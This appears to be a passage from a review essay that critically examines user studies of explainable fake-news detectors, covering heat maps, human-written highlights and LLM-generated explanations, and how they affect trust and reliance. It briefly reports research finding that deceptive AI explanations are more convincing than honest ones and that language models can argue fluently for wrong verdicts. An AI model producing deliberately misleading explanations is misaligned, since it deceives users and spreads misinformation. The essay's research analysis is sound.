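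Mohseni and colleagues found that people who were better at guessing the assistant's answers also shared more true stories (r = 0.305). They attribute this to users who understood the assistant and could avoid its failures. But being good at judging news could produce the whole correlation. By the same formula, someone who is right about 90% of stories would match the assistant 70% of the time, and someone who is right about 60% would match it 55% of the time, even if neither understood it at all.

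The explanations changed what people believed about the assistant. In written comments, 63.5% of the heat-map group mentioned the importance of keywords, compared with 17.9% of those who saw only the prediction. In the attribution group, 62.0% mentioned related articles and their sources, about twice the share in the heat-map group. But people who know that an assistant looks at keywords still don't know which ones it treats as signs of fake news, and attention weights can't show them because the weights aren't marked positive or negative. One participant twice felt sure of understanding the assistant, but then matched only one of its four answers.

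### Did the heat maps prevent overtrust?

At the end, participants estimated the assistant's accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100%. The team also measured how often participants agreed with the assistant.

| Version | Estimated accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 53.05% | about 0.70 |
| Heat maps | 45.55% | 0.51 |
| Attributions | 58.70% | about 0.70 |
| All explanations | 50.38% | about 0.70 |

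Mohseni and colleagues conclude that explanations helped people avoid overtrusting the assistant. They say that users of the heat maps discovered that the assistant relied on keywords, found this unconvincing and sensibly trusted it less.

The estimates don't support this, because no group overtrusted the assistant on average. The assistant was 75% accurate, but people who saw only its prediction underestimated its accuracy by 22 points, and the heat-map group underestimated it by 29. The attribution group trusted the assistant most and gave the closest estimate.

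Low agreement isn't a virtue in itself either. It helps only if people reject the wrong predictions and keep the right ones, and the team doesn't report agreement separately for the two. These invented readers show how much that matters:

| Reader | Agrees with right predictions | Agrees with wrong predictions | Overall agreement | Reader's own verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful sceptic | 68% | 0% | 51% | 76% |
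| Random sceptic | 51% | 51% | 51% | 50.5% |
| Selective truster | 85% | 25% | 70% | 82.5% |

Both sceptics agree with the assistant as often as the heat-map group did, but only one has learned anything about the assistant's mistakes. The selective truster agrees more often and does better than both. When the assistant is right three times out of four, a reader who doubts it indiscriminately rejects three right predictions for every wrong one.

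An agreement of 0.51 is also strangely low, because by the formula above, someone who ignored the assistant completely would agree with it about 59% of the time. This may be because a story seems to count as agreement only if the participant clicked to see the prediction and then agreed with it. People with all the explanations clicked for 95% of the stories they shared or reported, so they agreed with about 74% of the predictions they saw. The heat-map group used the assistant significantly less. If its members opened only 69% of the predictions and agreed with the same 74% of those, their score would be 0.51. In that case, the heat maps discouraged people from using the assistant without making them more critical of its predictions.

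The heat maps described only two detectors, but the assistant's prediction averaged four, at least in the version without explanations. If the heat-map version used the same average, its users lost trust because they saw an incomplete picture of the assistant.

One could defend the team's reading by arguing that detectors generalise poorly, though this experiment didn't measure that. The 75% applied to a selected queue of stories, and detectors that rely on wording often fail on news from elsewhere. A user who distrusts keywords may therefore be right in the long run, even after underestimating the assistant in this test. Mohseni and colleagues worded their claim more carefully in the version published in 2021. They wrote in the abstract that users adjusted their trust to their "perceptions of model limitations", whereas the preprint had referred only to the limitations.

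### More understanding, more time

XFake's own test had 147 valid participants, also from Mechanical Turk. Yang and colleagues gave them two tasks, checking facts and guessing the system's prediction, and measured accuracy and time. They report that explanations helped users understand and predict the system but slowed them down. They omit the figures for lack of space, and don't say whether explanations made people better at checking facts.

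Linder, a member of the XFake team, published a similar result with other researchers in 2021. Their participants assessed news statements and learned to predict an AI system's output. More detailed explanations made the system easier to understand but took more time and attention. For a moderator who reviews 200 posts a day, an extra 20 seconds per post would add more than an hour of work.

Many readers may decide that explanations aren't worth opening. Mohseni and colleagues cite a 2017 study of personalised news recommendations by ter Hoeve and others. A large majority of survey respondents wanted explanations, but when the researchers then offered them in a live test, readers didn't open them.

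### Highlights and sentences

XFake and the headline assistant both displayed what their models had computed. Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, instead studied how readers use explanations that are as good as a person could make them. They simulated the AI system. They marked the highlights by hand, using one colour for passages relevant to the article's truth and another for emotional language, and based the written explanations on texts by human fact-checkers. Because no detector produced these explanations, the question of whether they are faithful to one doesn't arise.

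The participants, 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists, judged eight news items before and after seeing the system's rating. One group saw only the rating, another also saw highlights and a readability grade, and another saw a written explanation. The rating was wrong for two of the eight items.

| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the system |
|---|---|---|
| System | 75% | |
| Crowdworkers | 73% | 82% |
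| Journalists | 88% | 89% |

Here the crowdworkers did better than the system. Their accuracy of 82% means about 6.6 correct answers out of eight, while the system rated six stories correctly. Even if they accepted all six of those ratings, they must have overruled at least 28% of the wrong ones. But the team had deliberately made the system wrong about one clearly true story and one clearly fake one, so that the errors would be easier to notice. A real detector probably makes many of its mistakes on harder stories, where readers are less able to correct it.

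These accuracies combine all three versions. Schmitt and colleagues credit the written explanations with bringing laypeople close to the level of experts. Their evidence is that the journalists were significantly more accurate than crowdworkers with highlights (p = 0.02) but not with written explanations (p = 0.32). The same argument would apply to the version with no explanation, where the difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.06). Each version had only eight to ten journalists, so the test could easily miss a real difference.

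A later paper, *Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025), reached the more modest conclusion that explanations don't consistently improve performance and can lead to overconfidence. Written explanations gave the highest median accuracy but also a wider spread of results. The paper isn't independent confirmation, because it builds on the same experiment, according to a summary by BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute. The title of *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking* (2023) also calls the benefits "modest" and says no single explanation suits everyone.

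Both kinds of explanation raised the crowdworkers' trust in the simulated system, whereas Mohseni's heat maps seem to have lowered trust, even though both systems were right 75% of the time. The most likely reason is that the simulated system's explanations looked more sensible, because a person chose its highlights while attention weights produced Mohseni's. If so, trust depends at least partly on how plausible the explanations look, and people could trust a bad detector with well-chosen highlights as much as a good one.

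Combining several explanations, as XFake does, is harder because the explanations can interact. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) describes two online experiments, one on Covid-19 and one on politics, with explanations based on a post's content, its social context, or both. The explanations generally helped people detect misinformation, but how much they helped depended on whether the content and social explanations agreed. The order in which people saw them could also matter, and its effect differed between the two topics.

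### Explanations written by language models

Language models can now write such explanations without a fact-checker. G-Defense, a system Wang and colleagues presented in April 2026, splits a claim into smaller ones and retrieves reports about each. GPT-3.5 then writes two texts for each smaller claim, one arguing that it is true and the other that it is false. A trained model compares the texts and gives a verdict on the whole claim, and the user sees only the texts that fit that verdict.

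Five annotators judged 30 claims as true, half true or false. They saw a claim either alone, with an explanation from G-Defense, or with one from an earlier version of the system. Wang and colleagues report that explanations clearly reduced the annotators' errors, and that G-Defense's reduced them slightly more than the earlier version's. If the same person judged a claim more than once, some of the improvement could come from having thought about it before.

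The experiment's result is hard to interpret because there was no condition in which annotators saw the verdict without the explanation. On the full test set, G-Defense correctly identifies an average of 64.5% of the claims in each class. Its accuracy is about the same, since the three classes are almost equally large. An annotator with no idea about a claim would be right a third of the time by guessing and about 64.5% of the time by copying the verdict. Copying would therefore cut that annotator's errors by almost half, even if the explanation were nonsense.

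At that accuracy, we should expect about 11 of the 30 claims to come with a wrong verdict and a text arguing for it. The paper doesn't separate these cases from the rest. These cases matter most, because a language model can write a convincing argument for a wrong verdict. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the competing texts from 1 to 5, GPT-3.5's explanations of why *true* claims were false still scored 4.30 for soundness.

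Texts for the correct side usually scored higher. With Llama 3.1 as the writer, for example, explanations of why true claims were true averaged 4.33 for soundness, compared with 3.57 for explanations of why they were false. G-Defense uses this difference to reach its verdict, but a user who sees only one text can't. One false claim in the paper is that researchers in Italy had found Covid-19 to be a bacterial disease that aspirin can cure. According to the text supporting the part about aspirin, the drug may benefit patients and reduce deaths. This sounds cautious and reasonable alone, but much weaker beside the opposing text's point that no confirmed evidence shows aspirin can treat the disease. Showing users both texts would let them make the same comparison as the system.

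The earlier version's evaluation suggests that fluency can hide a lack of substance. In *Explainable Fake News Detection With Large Language Model* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), ten volunteers and ChatGPT rated explanations of 30 claims. Lower scores for misleadingness are better.

| Explanation | Misleading (people) | Misleading (ChatGPT) | Readable (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences extracted from news reports | 2.46 | 2.90 | 2.44 |
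| Text by ChatGPT from the claim alone | 2.68 | 2.33 | 3.27 |
| Text by the 2024 system, using ChatGPT and reports | 1.97 | 1.77 | 3.56 |

People found ChatGPT's unsupported text easier to read than the extracted sentences, but more misleading. ChatGPT instead rated the extracted sentences as more misleading, perhaps because they were disjointed. A researcher who relied only on ChatGPT's ratings would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which text was more misleading, the measure that matters most for fake news.

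Human ratings are also less reliable than such averages make them look. In the 2026 study, the five annotators hardly agreed on how good each explanation was. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.36 for misleadingness and between 0.10 and 0.13 for informativeness, soundness and readability. The annotators agreed much more on which systems were better overall. Like the workers' ratings of dEFEND's comments, these scores measure only plausibility.

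A language model can also produce deliberately misleading explanations. According to its title, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) found that such systems can amplify belief in misinformation.

### When the system is wrong

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes conflicting earlier evidence that explanations sometimes help people use AI advice appropriately and sometimes make them rely on it too much. An experiment can tell these outcomes apart only if it reports results for right and wrong advice separately. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Show me the evidence*, with 208 people and eight claims from fact-checking sites. They used the language model Qwen2.5 to generate the predictions and explanations, and chose the claims so that half of the predictions were wrong.

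For each claim, participants could use the system's verdict or ask for more research. One group read why the system had reached its verdict, another read why it was certain or uncertain, and a control group saw only the verdict and its certainty as a percentage. Everyone could open two evidence documents on the same screen.

| Explanation | Used right predictions | Used wrong predictions | Difference |
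|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |

The explanations hardly changed how well people told right predictions from wrong ones (last column). Reasons for the verdict made people slightly more willing to use a prediction, right or wrong, and reasons for the uncertainty made them slightly less willing. None of these differences was significant. The explanations didn't cause overreliance or help people spot mistakes, although some participants said they had noticed errors in the system's logic by reading them.

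People used the explanations to read less. In the control group, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 57% of those who read reasons for the verdict and 55% of those who read reasons for the uncertainty. Reading less didn't make them noticeably worse at judging the predictions. But nearly everyone still opened at least one document, and the result might have been different if the system had offered no evidence.

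Each verdict explanation began by listing the parts of the evidence "with the most impact" on the predicted verdict, but nobody tested this by removing a passage to see whether the verdict changed. The language model had written the explanations after seeing a few examples, and the team had edited some of them to fit the format. According to one explanation, the claim that windmills never repay the energy used to build them comes from a misrepresented quotation. This is useful to know, but it may not be why the model answered "false".

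Other experiments with language models found larger effects. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes one in which people who received explanations from ChatGPT were less accurate when its answer was wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a study of factual questions, compared explanations with links to sources. Explanations were better at getting people to accept correct answers, but sources also made people less likely to accept incorrect ones. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies than when it was consistent or absent.

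*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several forms of assistance on claims its model was unsure about. Some helped most when the model was right but did the most harm when it was wrong, so they didn't improve overall accuracy. The best results in any of these experiments came from leaving out the model's judgement and showing only the evidence, together with search results. This raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the model was right and had no significant effect where it was wrong.

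Evidence helps readers only if they look at it, and in earlier studies cited by Warren and colleagues, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. Warren and colleagues found that far more people opened the documents in their own interface, but participants who trusted the system more tended to use the evidence less (r = −0.29) and the explanations more (r = 0.26). Both correlations are weak, but they suggest that the users most likely to accept a wrong verdict are also the least likely to check it.

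Readers may also want to know where the evidence comes from. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources so that familiar outlets wouldn't influence participants, and many participants complained. Some tried to work out the source from a document's format and language. Others took numbers and statistics as a sign of a respectable source, although these can be made up too.
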